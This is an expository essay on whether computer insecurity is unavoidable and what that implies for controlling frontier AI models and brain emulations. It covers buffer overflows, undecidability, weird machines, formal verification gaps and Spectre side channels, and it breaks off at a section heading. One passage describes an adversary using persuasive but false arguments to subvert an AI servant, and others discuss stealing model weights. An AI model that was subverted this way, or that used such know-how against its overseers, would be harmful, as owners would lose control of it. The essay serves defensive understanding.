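# Whether computer insecurity is unavoidable, and what follows for the control of powerful computing

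## What computer insecurity is, and why control of computing turns on it

A computer is insecure when someone can make it do what its owner has forbidden, or can take from it what the owner meant to keep. The damage is usually ordinary, such as a stolen password, a ransom demand, or a website that goes down for a day. But some computers hold or run things that governments would go to great lengths to obtain or destroy, including large artificial intelligence (AI) models and the clusters of processors that train and run them. Whether engineers can secure these machines is a factual question with political consequences. If they can, law and ownership largely settle who controls the machines. Otherwise, control may pass to whoever is best at breaking in, and legal ownership matters less.

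### A missing check

Suppose a web server asks each visitor for a name and reserves 64 bytes of memory for it. The programmer assumed that nobody would send a longer name, and wrote a routine that copies whatever arrives. In a simple memory layout, the next 8 bytes hold the address of the instruction that the processor will run when the routine ends. A visitor who sends 72 bytes overwrites that address with the last 8. If the visitor chooses those 8 bytes well, the processor jumps to instructions the visitor has chosen, which in effect gives the visitor control of the server. The programmer could have prevented this with a bounds check, one more line of code that rejects any name longer than 64 bytes.

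The missing line is a *vulnerability*, a flaw or condition in a system that lets someone violate its security policy. The *security policy* is the set of rules, written or implied, that define what each party may do with the system. Here the policy lets visitors submit names and lets only the operator choose what runs on the machine. The 72-byte message is an *exploit*, a working method of using a vulnerability to gain something the policy forbids. The vulnerability is a *zero-day* as long as nobody who could repair the server knows about it. A *patch* is a corrected version of the program, and it protects only the machines where it is installed. Security engineers call the time between when a patch is published and when it is installed the *patch gap*. This gap can be dangerous for those who are slow to install the patch, because attackers can use the patch to locate the vulnerability.

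Adding the check is not enough to secure the server, which also depends on an operating system, the compiler that turned the programmer's code into machine instructions, the processor, and the small programs built into its chips. A system's *trusted computing base* is all the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. "Trusted" is slightly misleading, because it means only that the system depends on these parts, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on them. Peter Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought people often had no such reason. According to the notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), computers contain many smaller computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s that nobody has rigorously re-engineered to withstand modern attacks. His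 example was the baseband chip, which runs low-level control programs in a mobile phone and has well-documented bugs that let an attacker take over the phone remotely.

A vulnerability need not be a mistake in code. At the Black Hat security conference in 2014, Rob Ragan and Oscar Salazar of the firm Bishop Fox showed how to assemble a large pool of computing power out of free accounts at cloud providers. Peters (2014) reported in *CloudBot* that they needed no malicious software and got the reliability of a commercial cloud service for free. Every processor involved presumably did what its designers intended. The scheme was an abuse because it broke the providers' rules about what free accounts are for, and it worked because the sign-up process was too weak to enforce those rules. A security claim therefore always involves a policy as well as a system, and the same machine can be secure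 under one policy and insecure under another.

### Three claims inside one word

People who call computer insecurity unavoidable may have any of three claims in mind, and these differ a good deal in strength:

- *No universal checker.* No general method can examine every possible program and certify correctly whether it is free of flaws.
- *A flaw in everything.* Every useful system that people actually deploy contains flaws that someone can find.
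- *Attack always pays.* Breaking in always costs less than the protected thing is worth.

The claim that there is no universal checker is a matter of mathematics, a consequence of what logicians call undecidability. The other two claims do not follow from it. Although no single method works for all programs, some method may still work for a particular one. Anybody who reads the repaired server routine, for example, can see that it never writes past the 64th byte. Engineers also choose which programs to write. They can keep to programs simple enough to check, or use a checker that rejects every program it cannot certify, including some harmless ones. They can prevent some kinds of flaw without analysing any programs in advance. A programming language can insert a bounds check before every write to memory, so that a program about to overrun its space stops instead, provided the language itself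 works.

Every system may still have a flaw. Real systems are large, their makers work in a hurry, and they depend on components like the baseband chips Eckersley mentions. But these are facts about engineering practice and money, so anyone who claims that every system is flawed has to support it with the record of what people have built and broken.

Whether attack always pays is different again, because the answer depends on prices. Let *F* be the cost of finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it, *m* the further cost of using the exploit on each target, *n* the number of targets that share the flaw, and *v* the value of one target to the attacker. Leaving aside the chance of failure and of punishment, the attacker comes out ahead when

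*nv* > *F* + *nm*, or equivalently *v* > *m* + *F*/*n*.

Suppose a flaw costs $1 million to find and $100 to use each time. If only one machine in the world has it, that machine must be worth more than $1,000,100 to the attacker. If 10,000 machines have it, each need only be worth a little over $200, even though the code and the flaw are the same. A system can therefore contain a flaw that someone could find and still be unprofitable for anyone to attack. And if an attacker can bribe an administrator cheaply enough, attacking a system can be profitable even when its software is flawless.

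The formula also shows the trade-off in having everyone use a single design. Such a design can attract heavy investment in its defence, which raises *F*, but a successful break-in then compromises every copy, which raises *n*. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Eckersley considered it unsettled in 2015 whether a diversity of designs makes systems safer on balance, though many people say it does.

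There is reason to think that prices often favour the attacker. Governments pay for ways into other people's machines, and Anderson's standard textbook, *Security Engineering*, warns that their tools quite often reach criminals sooner or later. A criminal who gets a state's exploit this way has paid very little of *F*. The security analyst Dan Geer suggested in a 2014 keynote (reproduced by Kill Screen) that the field's tools favoured offence at the time, at least if "tool" is defined broadly. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, a 2012 essay by the programmer who wrote the Crypto++ cryptography library, complains more broadly that the economics of security look very unfavourable to the defender in every field except cryptography.

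That exception shows that "always" is too strong. A modern cipher might use a secret key of 128 binary digits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. An attacker who tried a billion billion keys a second would need roughly eleven trillion years to try them all. If no shortcut exists (and cryptographers rely on the unproven assumption that none does), guessing the key would cost more than anything the cipher protects is worth. The essay quotes Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and early designer of digital money, who argued from this that if people could make computers as resistant to malicious software as a good cipher is to guessing, it would not matter how clever an adversary's software was or what goals it had. The essay describes this hope as quite forlorn, noting that even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, programs whose whole purpose is security, had design and coding flaws that left the machines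 running them open to attack. An attacker who cannot guess the key can try to steal it from the computer that stores it, at the ordinary price of a break-in.

A weaker claim survives, that attacking is profitable for many systems and more often as the prize grows. Even this may be too general. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four ways AI could change the contest and finds the field too varied for one answer on whether offence or defence will gain. But for the question of who can control powerful computers, the most valuable targets matter most, because *v* is largest there and the attacker may be a state that doesn't need to make a profit.

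### What an attacker can take

*High-value computation* is computing whose theft, hijacking or sabotage would matter to states. The current examples are frontier AI models and the clusters that run them. Theft, hijacking and sabotage are different kinds of loss, so a defence against one may be of little use against another.

An attacker can copy data, including an AI model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever copies the weights has the model. The owner still has it too and may not notice the theft. A later patch can't recover the copy, so a defender must prevent even a single theft for as long as the model remains valuable.

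Attackers can also steal processor time, and they have done so for a long time. A *botnet* is a network of hijacked computers that follow a stranger's instructions in the background. Scientific American's excerpt from *Spam*, a history of junk mail, describes a botnet called Storm, whose operators queued up work and spread it across the machines of people who didn't know they were contributing. *Zero Botnets*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists uses of hijacked machines: phishing, ransomware, fake votes for online content, fraudulent clicks on advertisements, and attacks that knock websites offline. Owners can take back stolen processor time, unlike a stolen file. They have some chance of noticing the theft, because they can't use the cycles the attacker is using, and they can end it by removing the attacker or unplugging the machine.

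An attacker can also sabotage the machine, or take control of it and use it for other purposes. For example, an intruder can alter a model's weights without copying them, so that the owner runs a model that behaves as the intruder wishes. Eckersley worried about attacks on systems that manage power grids and similar infrastructure. As Open Philanthropy recorded, a successful attack on these systems can do extensive damage very quickly, and an AI that keeps the grid stable would itself become a source of risk.

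States treat these losses differently. *Hacks, Leaks, and Breaches*, an issue of the social research magazine Limn, describes a doctrine among intelligence and defence officials in the United States and its close allies. It holds that breaking into foreign computers in peacetime to steal information is radically different from using that access to cause "effects", such as wrecked centrifuges or a failed electricity grid. Every state steals information from every other. If officials apply this doctrine to AI, they would treat the quiet copying of a frontier model as espionage and respond mildly, even though the copy might be worth more than any centrifuge.

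An owner can usually tell whether someone has seized control of a simple machine, but the policy for a machine that reasons is hard to write down. The 2012 essay describes an adversary who uses a persuasive but wrong argument to talk the owner, or the owner's robot servant, into serving the adversary's ends, without a memory overflow or a leaked password. To call the servant subverted, one has to say what its goals should have been, so the essay's author concludes that fully securing such a system is not very different from giving an AI the right goals to begin with. Szabo disagreed in a reply under the essay, calling talk of goals vague unless it concerned actual algorithms. The disagreement matters less for theft of files or processor time, where the owner's wishes are plain enough.

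### Brain emulation: the argument in conditional form

Whole brain emulation, a technology that does not yet exist, would expose its owners to all of these losses at once, and two authors used it to work out what computer insecurity implies for policy. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, defines it as scanning a particular brain in fine detail and using the scan to build a software model that behaves, on suitable hardware, essentially as the original brain did. Copying a brain this way would not require understanding how it produces thought. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, later wrote in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) that emulation would require enough computing power, a project with the money to buy it, a scanner of sufficient resolution, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running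 program.

Emulating a human brain is a distant prospect. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide the work into recording brain activity, mapping brain structure and simulating brains. Researchers have got furthest with very small animals. They can map every connection in a roundworm with 302 neurons, as the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* explains, but a human brain has around 86 billion neurons, and mapping all their connections is far beyond present technology and budgets. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

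Emulation matters here because it would turn a worker into a file. Sandberg speaks of "copyable human capital". In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley said that an emulation could make as many copies of itself as its resources allowed. The copies would share a goal and need little management, so a thousandfold increase in resources could become a thousandfold increase in capacity. A billionaire today who is a poor leader will struggle to build an effective organisation, but an emulation with the same resources would not. If so, processor time would be the scarce resource. Whoever held more of it could run more workers, and whoever stole it would gain a workforce. Emulations could also be abused. Sandberg remarked, in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, that digital minds could be edited or instantly erased, and that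 people might copy and bootleg them.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger of brain emulation depends on the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe if economic property rights in processor time are essentially enforceable, but its arrival is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal. Making the technology open would make it safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if "computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable". They point to some arguments that these computers may be securable, and tentatively conclude that it would be good policy to pursue emulation through open science and free software.

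The three kinds of loss help explain the link between security and openness. Publishing the software means giving up on preventing copies. Once everybody has it, a party's strength depends on how many processors it can run the software on. If owners can keep control of their processors, power is spread about as widely as the ownership of computers, and no one gains a sudden lead by keeping the software secret. If they can't, the best thieves can run the published software on every machine they capture. A party that expects to lose its machines also has reason to act early. Eckersley made a similar point about emulations themselves in May 2015, saying that groups of them that feared one another might have an incentive to attack first, and that the fighting could escalate in ways nobody anticipated.

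The argument depends on what "unavoidable" means. The pessimistic branch requires processor time to be "easy to steal", so attacks must be routinely profitable at scale, even after the law has done what it can. The absence of a universal checker would not be enough to establish that, and a flaw in every system probably wouldn't be either. A skilled thief can open almost any car, yet property in cars is enforceable enough for an economy, because stealing one takes effort, risks prison and yields an object that the police can trace. In his reply to the 2012 essay, Szabo named law as the one other subject that mattered as much as computer security. Another participant in that discussion answered that it is easier to restrain the weak than the strong, and that the legal system itself depends on the loyalty of the forces that enforce it. That seems right, and it is a problem for the optimistic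 branch, because the parties most likely to steal high-value computation are states, which no police force restrains.

The conditionals also leave a mixed case unresolved. Owners might be able to enforce their property rights in processor time, because a hijacked cluster is large and conspicuous, but be unable to keep software secret, because files leak from almost everywhere. Eckersley and Sandberg's first conditional would then count in favour of safety, but their second would be hard to apply, because it refers to keeping computers secure without specifying against what. This matters for AI because stealing weights and stealing cluster time require very different operations.

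The paper's tentative optimism was about whether computers can be made secure, not about the machines of its day, and it is compatible with thinking that hardly any computers are secure. Open Philanthropy noted in August 2015 that Eckersley was among the researchers who believed that truly secure systems would require rebuilding the hardware from the ground up. One reason he gave was the *side channel*, information that leaks through the physical or timing effects of a computation rather than its intended output. For example, the time a chip takes or the power it draws can help an attacker get in. Most devices leak in this way because their designers traded security for speed. A policy of openness applies to the machines that exist when it takes effect, so someone who accepts in principle that computers can be made secure still has to ask whether the hardware will be rebuilt by then.

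Eckersley and Sandberg also think it would be safer for emulation to come sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. They add, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscience fully understands them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. In a computer model from the same year, Sandberg estimated how many emulations a million dollars could run on the day the technology first succeeds. If computing power is the last ingredient to arrive, the number is between a thousandth of an emulation and one. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, processors may already be cheap, and the number can be enormous. Yet in the model those cases tend to come earlier than the ones that wait on hardware. An early date therefore does not guarantee a gradual start, which depends more on computing still being scarce relative to what emulations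 need. Sandberg warned that the model's inputs were largely his own guesses.

Later writers have doubted that emulation deserves this much attention. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely to ever compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that work towards whole emulations would first produce partial ones, which would give AI researchers dangerous capabilities. If that is correct, open emulation research could be harmful even on perfectly secure computers, and the optimistic conditional fails for a reason outside the framework behind it.

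The doubts about emulation leave the structure of the argument largely intact, because it requires only that people can copy an emulation and that the emulation turns processor time into valuable work. Both are also true of AI models. Eckersley himself extended the argument to AI in 2015, when he told Open Philanthropy that private development of AI risked concentrating power in a small group, and that opening it up might help but had to be weighed against possible downsides.

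People disagree about whether computer insecurity is unavoidable. Some hold that flaws in software, or in the chips and supply chains it depends on, will always let a determined attacker in. Others say that engineers already know how to build systems that keep attackers out, or that defenders with automated tools will find the flaws first. People also disagree about who should control powerful computing. One camp would entrust it to a few heavily guarded holders, and another would spread it widely and openly. A third expects that nobody can keep such systems secure, and would rely instead on deterrence, verification or restraint.

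## The theoretical case that flaws cannot be ruled out

Computer scientists have known since the mid-twentieth century that no program can check every other program for flaws. Some writers have argued from this result that all useful software must contain vulnerabilities, or that the supply of them is infinite. The theorem is sound, but most of the claims they add do not follow from it.

### Why no checker works on every program

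Some programs finish and others run forever. The *halting problem* is to find a method that takes any program and reports correctly whether it will finish. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, explains why the obvious methods fail. Running the program for a million steps is not enough, because it might stop at step 1,000,001. Checking whether the whole memory returns to an earlier state detects programs that loop, but it misses programs that run forever without repeating a state. A program with unlimited memory can do this by, for example, writing one more zero at every step.

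Alan Turing proved in 1936 that every other method fails too. Suppose someone had a program, HALTS, that always predicted correctly whether a program will stop. We could then write a second program, CONTRARY, that runs HALTS on CONTRARY's own text. CONTRARY then loops forever if HALTS predicts it will stop, and stops if HALTS predicts it will loop. HALTS is wrong about CONTRARY either way, so HALTS cannot exist. A problem that no program can answer correctly in every case is called *undecidable*.

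The same difficulty applies to security, as can be shown by a *reduction*, an argument that a solution to one problem would also solve another. Suppose a checker called SECURE could tell whether any given program ever violates a policy, such as the web server's rule that only the operator chooses what runs. For any program P, we can build a larger program that first runs P in a sealed area, where it can do no harm, and then, if P finishes, lets a visitor choose what runs. The larger program violates the policy exactly when P halts, so SECURE's verdict on it would solve the halting problem for P. Nothing can do that for every P, so SECURE cannot exist. Evans uses the same construction for viruses, with a shadow copy of the file system as the sealed area. He needs the copy because P might otherwise infect files itself and then run forever.

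By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, whether or not it concerns security (Böhme, 2024, *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*). A property is semantic if it concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The property "never lets a visitor take control" meets both conditions, so it is undecidable.

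Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved a similar result from the attacker's side. He imagined a program that carries a copy of the virus detector and runs it on itself. If the detector flags the program as a virus, the program does nothing, so it isn't a virus. If the detector classifies it as harmless, it infects other programs. The detector is wrong in both cases, so no detector can classify every program correctly.

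Cohen wrote that every detection scheme will miss some virus, but that any particular virus can be caught by some scheme. This is a much weaker claim than saying that one virus gets past every scheme, or that every program has something hidden in it. He also suggested that defenders might accept some false alarms, and refusing the self-contradicting virus would be a harmless false alarm.

The theorems also assume unlimited memory, which no physical machine has. Evans points out that one could in principle settle the halting problem for a real computer by running it for as many steps as its memory has possible configurations. If it has not stopped by then, it has repeated a configuration and will never stop. This would take far too many steps to be practical, but because it is possible in principle, applying undecidability to real machines requires a further argument.

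### Spring's argument from the number of states

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, asks whether undiscovered vulnerabilities are few enough to be worth eliminating, or so numerous that defenders should spend their money on fast patching and on systems that survive break-ins. He concludes that their number is essentially unlimited, and that under the present way of computing nobody can produce useful software without vulnerabilities.

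Spring models a program as a Turing machine, the idealised computer with unlimited memory that Turing used in his proof. He then supposes a function *v*(*m*, *n*, *i*) that gives 1 if machine *m*, running on input *n*, is secure in the state numbered *i*, and 2 if it is vulnerable in that state. To define *v* properly, he says, we must know which state numbers are in use. If there is a largest number, the machine stops at that state, and if the numbers never end, the machine never stops. Anyone who could compute *v* could therefore solve the halting problem. So *v* is not computable, and no general method can find all the vulnerable states.

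The conclusion is correct, but this argument for it is weak. If *i* counts steps, and the policy forbids states that can be recognised by inspection, a computer can label state *i* by running the program for *i* steps and checking the result. It can't in general determine whether the program will *ever* reach a vulnerable state, which is the question in the reduction to SECURE. The difficulty in Spring's version also comes entirely from the number of states rather than from security, so the same argument would make it impossible to label the states red and blue. The operator of a web server intends it to run forever and so already knows that it has no last state, but this is not evidence that any of its states is vulnerable.

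Spring also wrongly explains "undecidable" as "uncountable". A set is countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so the set of all programs is countable, and so is every collection of programs, including undecidable ones such as the set of programs that halt. This matters because Spring says that uncountably many vulnerabilities would mean there are always more to find, but undecidability gives no reason to think that vulnerabilities are uncountable.

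His answer to the point about finite memory is a calculation. Suppose a program on a mid-range phone can use 3.5 gigabytes. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the memory has

256^3,500,000,000 ≈ 10^8,428,839,878

possible states. Cryptographers regard about 10^77 possibilities as beyond any search. Nobody will ever check the states of the phone one at a time, and Spring infers that for practical purposes we may treat it as infinite.

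A proof can cover every state without checking them one at a time. The 64 bytes that the repaired server routine fills have 2^512, or about 10^154, possible contents, far too many to search. Yet the routine is easy to verify, because every byte it writes lies between the 1st and the 64th, whatever the name is. Programmers call a fact like this, which stays true on every pass through a loop, a *loop invariant*.

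Spring calls the reduction that loop invariants achieve powerful but still too small. He calculates that even if verifiers found a single statement to cover each kilobyte of memory, 10^1,028,912 possible interactions between the statements would remain. That figure matches the number of ways in which some 3.4 million statements could each be true or false. But a verifier who has proved all the statements knows that they are all true, which leaves one combination. Spring's calculation treats the kilobytes as independent, and if they are, the verifier needs only 3.4 million proofs. In real programs the parts depend on one another, and Spring is right that accurate statements are then harder to find. But that difficulty concerns the labour of verification and has little to do with the number of states.

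He also argues for the infinite model on the grounds that a program connected to a network can read and write without end, which in effect gives it unlimited external memory. Some security properties don't need that model, though it may well be the right one for predicting everything the program will do. The repaired server's invariant, for example, will hold for each name it receives, no matter how many arrive.

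The conclusion depends considerably on choices that engineers could change, as Spring's own remedy shows. He suggests writing software, or at least the parts that read outside input, in deliberately restricted languages that let programmers prove more about the code. (He wrongly ranks the languages he recommends for interfaces below finite-state machines in expressive power, when they are above them, but the error does not undermine his suggestion.) Some ordinary code is already simple enough. He cites an analysis of 1,100 Android applications in which 22% of the non-trivial methods, the small routines that make up a program, had at least one decidable property. He adds that restricted languages would not prevent design errors, because a program can do exactly what its designer asked and still do the wrong thing.

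### A program that manufactures flaws

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, approach the same question by building the Vulnerability Factory, a 622-line C program. It begins with eleven functions, each containing one classic flaw, such as copying text into a fixed space without checking its length. Each time the program runs, it reads a counter *n*, writes a new module with five more flaws, compiles the module and adds one to the counter. The details of the flaws change with *n*. For example, the overflow in module *n* occurs in a space of 16 + *n* bytes, so an exploit for one module needs altering before it works on another.

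After *k* runs there are 11 + 5*k* vulnerabilities. The total exceeds any limit *C* once *k* is greater than (*C* − 11)/5, so passing a million takes 199,998 runs. Because the total can pass any limit, the paper concludes that this one program has infinitely many vulnerabilities, and that the set of all software vulnerabilities is therefore infinite.

One objection they anticipate is that the flaws are all the same five with different numbers. They answer that the CVE system, the standard public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, counts flaws separately when they are in separate components and can be fixed independently. Another is that the published program contains only eleven flaws. They reply that vulnerabilities lie in what a program does when it runs as well as in its source text. This is less convincing than it looks, since the factory's owner could correct five templates and prevent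 the infinitely many flaws it would otherwise go on to produce.

The most serious objection is that the result is tautological, because a machine built to produce vulnerabilities will produce them, and this is no evidence about the ones that programmers leave behind by accident. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos answer that theirs is a proof of existence, and that the size of a set doesn't depend on where its members came from. This is sound set theory, but hardly anybody doubted that the set of possible flaws is infinite, since there is no end to the programs people could write badly. One could just as well build a factory whose templates include the missing checks, and it would produce correct modules forever without persuading anyone that software is safe. People disagree about whether the flaws in a single program ever run out as its maintainers keep repairing it. Leverett and van der Ham-de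 Vos concede that it may still be possible to find and patch every vulnerability in a particular well-engineered piece of software.

The paper also separates vulnerabilities from exploits, and this distinction is more useful than the theorem. It cites one estimate that attackers had exploited 2.6% of tracked vulnerabilities in 2019, and another that puts the cumulative share at about 6%. The US government's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, under 0.75% of the more than 200,000 flaws published. Writing an exploit takes skilled work, with a median of 22 days in one study the paper cites, and most flaws aren't worth the effort.

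The small share is less reassuring than it sounds. According to the paper, if three or four families of software run on 90% of machines, one exploit for each is enough to put all those machines at risk. The percentages also include only the attacks that someone noticed, and they average over much software that nobody has much reason to attack, whereas attackers have good reason to target a cluster that trains a frontier model.

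### Exploits as programs

While Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos count flaws, Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, examines what an attacker can do with one. He starts from the idea that a programmer has a machine in mind, with certain states and permitted moves between them, and writes software to make a general-purpose computer behave like it. The computer has far more possible states than the intended machine. Most of them correspond to nothing the programmer had in mind, and Dullien calls these *weird states*.

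A bug, a faulty memory chip or a corrupted file can put the computer into a weird state. The software keeps processing input by its usual rules, which now have unplanned effects. The attacker in effect has a new computer, in which each input acts as an instruction. Dullien calls it a *weird machine*, and an exploit is a program for it that violates the security policy. The phrase predates his paper, and Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces it to a talk that described exploitation as using crafted inputs to find and program a machine inside the target.

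Dullien wrote two versions of the same small server to show how much depends on the way a program is built. The server stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets. When someone sends a stored password, the server returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. Passwords are 32 bits long, and the policy is that an attacker must do no better than guessing. Dullien then lets the attacker stop the server at any moment and flip any one bit in memory, except in the few cells that the processor uses as scratch space.

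The faster version stores each pair with the address of the next pair, a structure called a linked list. The attacker stores and retrieves pairs of his own until they lie next to the victim's. He then flips one digit in an address, so that it points one cell too far along. The server now reads one of the attacker's stored secrets as a password. When he sends that number, the server accepts it and releases what it treats as the used entry, which writes a bookkeeping number (12, in Dullien's example) over the victim's password. The attacker sends 12 and receives the victim's secret. The server ran every instruction in its proper order, so a defence that checks only for hijacked instructions would not have detected the attack.

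The slower version keeps the pairs in a plain row and searches it from the beginning each time. Dullien examines every effect a flipped digit could have there. It might change a stored password or secret, blank one out, or give two pairs the same password. He shows that in each case an attacker who cannot flip digits could get the same result with at most 10,000 extra messages. Even if all of those messages were guesses at the password, the chance that any of them would be right is about 1 in 430,000.

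Dullien concludes from the pair that complexity helps the attacker, even in something as small as a linked list. He argues that experts often misjudge whether a flaw is exploitable because they are predicting what someone might do with a computer that nobody has programmed before. He thinks an attacker with enough time to prepare will usually succeed. But he also shows that a programmer can sometimes prove that corrupted memory gives an attacker no useful advantage, which is more than most people would expect. His proof covers only a 45-line program and an attacker who can flip a single bit, and he leaves two of the supporting lemmas for readers to confirm from the code. It is still a counterexample to the idea that any fault is enough to let a clever attacker in.

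### What a proof leaves out

The discussion so far has taken the policy as given. Dullien remarks that nobody can define a flaw without some idea of the correct program, and for most software that idea exists only in the programmer's head. *Formal verification*, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification, requires somebody to write that idea down. The proof covers only what they wrote, so if they left out something that matters, the program can satisfy its specification and still be insecure.

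Böhme describes several ways this happens. One is that nobody thought of the property. In 2018 Google released a tool for cropping pictures on Android phones, and in 2023 researchers found that the cropped part was still in the file. Someone who had cropped a credit card number out of a photo before sharing it had shared the number too. In hindsight, cropping should obviously remove the data, but a specification that described only how the picture looks would have missed that requirement.

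In other cases people know the property but define it too narrowly. "The attacker must not run code of his own" is clear enough in English, but a checker needs something more concrete, such as a list of forbidden operations. An attacker can avoid everything on the list and still run his own code. People also make mistakes in the translation into formal language itself. Böhme cites a study in which researchers and learners made many errors when translating English statements into a widely used logic.

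A proof is always about a model of the system, and the model leaves things out. For example, a program might wipe a secret key from memory after using it. If the program never reads that memory again, the compiler may remove the wiping step as unnecessary. The result is equivalent to the original by the rules of the language, but the key is still in memory. Similarly, a proof of confidentiality for the operating system kernel seL4 did not cover the small timing differences that the Spectre attack later exploited.

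Böhme concludes that we must assume exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large system. His 28 examples make a strong case that gaps between specifications and what people want are common, but there is no proof that every specification omits something important. A short specification for a simple device may well be complete. Nobody can prove that it is, though, because it would have to match what people want, which isn't a mathematical object. The gap should therefore grow with the difficulty of saying what one wants. It is narrow for a server that hands out secrets in exchange for passwords, and very wide for a machine that reasons and acts on its owner's behalf.

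His remedy is to treat a proof as one step in a cycle. Engineers prove the system secure, invite people to attack it, add whatever the successful attacks reveal to the specification, and prove it again. This seems sensible for most software, where what defenders learn from each failure outweighs the harm it does. It is less attractive for model weights, because the attack that reveals a gap in the specification may also be the one that steals the weights. Their owners would have to find the gaps by testing practice systems, or learn from other people's losses.

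### How much this settles

Undecidability is a serious obstacle for people who must judge code that others have chosen, such as the maker of a virus scanner or a company that rents computers to strangers. It matters much less to the operator of a valuable cluster, who can refuse every program that lacks a proof, though this means giving up most existing software.

If every useful system does contain a flaw, the likelier reasons are the ones Böhme and Dullien describe, that people specify systems badly and make them too complicated to reason about. Undecidability does not explain why every useful system would be flawed.

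The theory does not establish how hard flaws are to find. Spring leaves open whether defenders could make the next vulnerability so laborious to find that it is not worth an attacker's effort. They could do this for Dullien's server by giving up some speed. Whether they can do it for a whole computer depends partly on its processor, which all of these software proofs assume works correctly.

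## The case that hardware and supply chains cannot be fully trusted

Even if a machine's software is correct and its processor always computes the right answer, an attacker may be able to exploit the time the processor takes, the power it draws, the tiny electric charges that hold its data, or how little most owners know about the factory that made it.

### Leaks through time and power

Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. It always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right, so an attacker who can time the replies can work out the letters one by one. This takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, whereas a blind search could take 26⁸, or about 209 billion. The programmer can close this side channel, the reply time, by making the program always compare all eight letters,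 but the program then runs slower.

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist then at Xerox, described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer wants to run a stranger's program on private data and be sure that the program leaks none of it. Even if files and messages are blocked, the program can compute heavily for a second to signal a 1 and idle for a second to signal a 0, and another program on the same machine can read the signal from how fast its own work runs. Lampson called this a *covert channel*. It works like a side channel, except that the leak is deliberate. He proposed making the program's use of the machine follow a pattern fixed in advance, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless work. He accepted that this might be too inefficient, and suggested that owners could instead limit how fast the channel carries data.

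Attackers can measure more than time. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) lists attacks that used radio emissions, power lines, microphones and even a smartphone's light sensor. For a long time these attacks mainly worried people who wrote encryption software, because they revealed only data that a program was actually computing with. A programmer could protect the few routines that handled secrets and ignore the rest.

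### Spectre

That changed in 2018. A fast processor guesses which instructions come next instead of waiting for slow memory. It starts work on the likely ones and discards the results if the guess was wrong, which is called *speculative execution*. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) explains that designers assumed wrong guesses didn't affect security because the processor undoes them.

The processor does not undo everything, though. Suppose the web server from earlier also offers 64 public messages, with a bounds check that rejects any request for a message beyond the 64th. A visitor asks for number 5,000. While the check is still running, the processor predicts that the request will pass, reads whatever lies at that position (perhaps part of a password) and fetches a memory location that depends on the value it read. Then the check fails and the processor cancels the work. But the fetched location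 is still in the *cache*, a small store of recently used data, so it is quicker to read than the others. By timing reads, the visitor can identify that location and work out the secret value, even though the bounds check is correct.

McIlroy and colleagues, who worked at Google on the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, argue that such leaks are a consequence of making processors fast. Programmers work with a simplified model of the processor that leaves out the cache and much else, so many different internal states look the same to a program. The differences between those states can hold information, and a program with a clock can read any that affect speed. Caches affect speed by design. Coarser clocks don't solve the problem, because an attacker can repeat the measurement until the difference is large enough to see.

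They also tried to fix the problem in software. Making the processor stop guessing at every branch in the code made a standard test run 2.8 times slower. Forcing out-of-range requests back into range caused a 10% slowdown, and a broader version of the same idea caused 19%, but neither covered every form of the attack. They found no workable defence against one form, in which the processor reads a location before an earlier write to it has finished. One of their colleagues accidentally removed some of the defences while making the code faster. Chrome eventually stopped relying on software to separate websites within one process and gave each site its own process, so that the hardware keeps them apart.

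This is good evidence that nobody had a complete software fix for the processors of 2019. The paper also claims that these leaks are fundamental to any machine that simulates another, which seems too strong. Its mathematical model shows how hidden state can leak, but a processor whose timing never depended on its data would satisfy the same definition of correctness and leak nothing through timing. Such a processor would be slow, and few customers would buy it.

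How fast a channel leaks also matters. The Google team read memory at a little over 1,000 bytes a second in its best case. At 1,000 bytes a second, stealing a 32-byte encryption key takes about a thirtieth of a second, while stealing a model with a trillion bytes of weights would take about 32 years. So a leak like this threatens the owner of a large model mainly by exposing the keys and passwords that guard the model.

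### Memory that changes by itself

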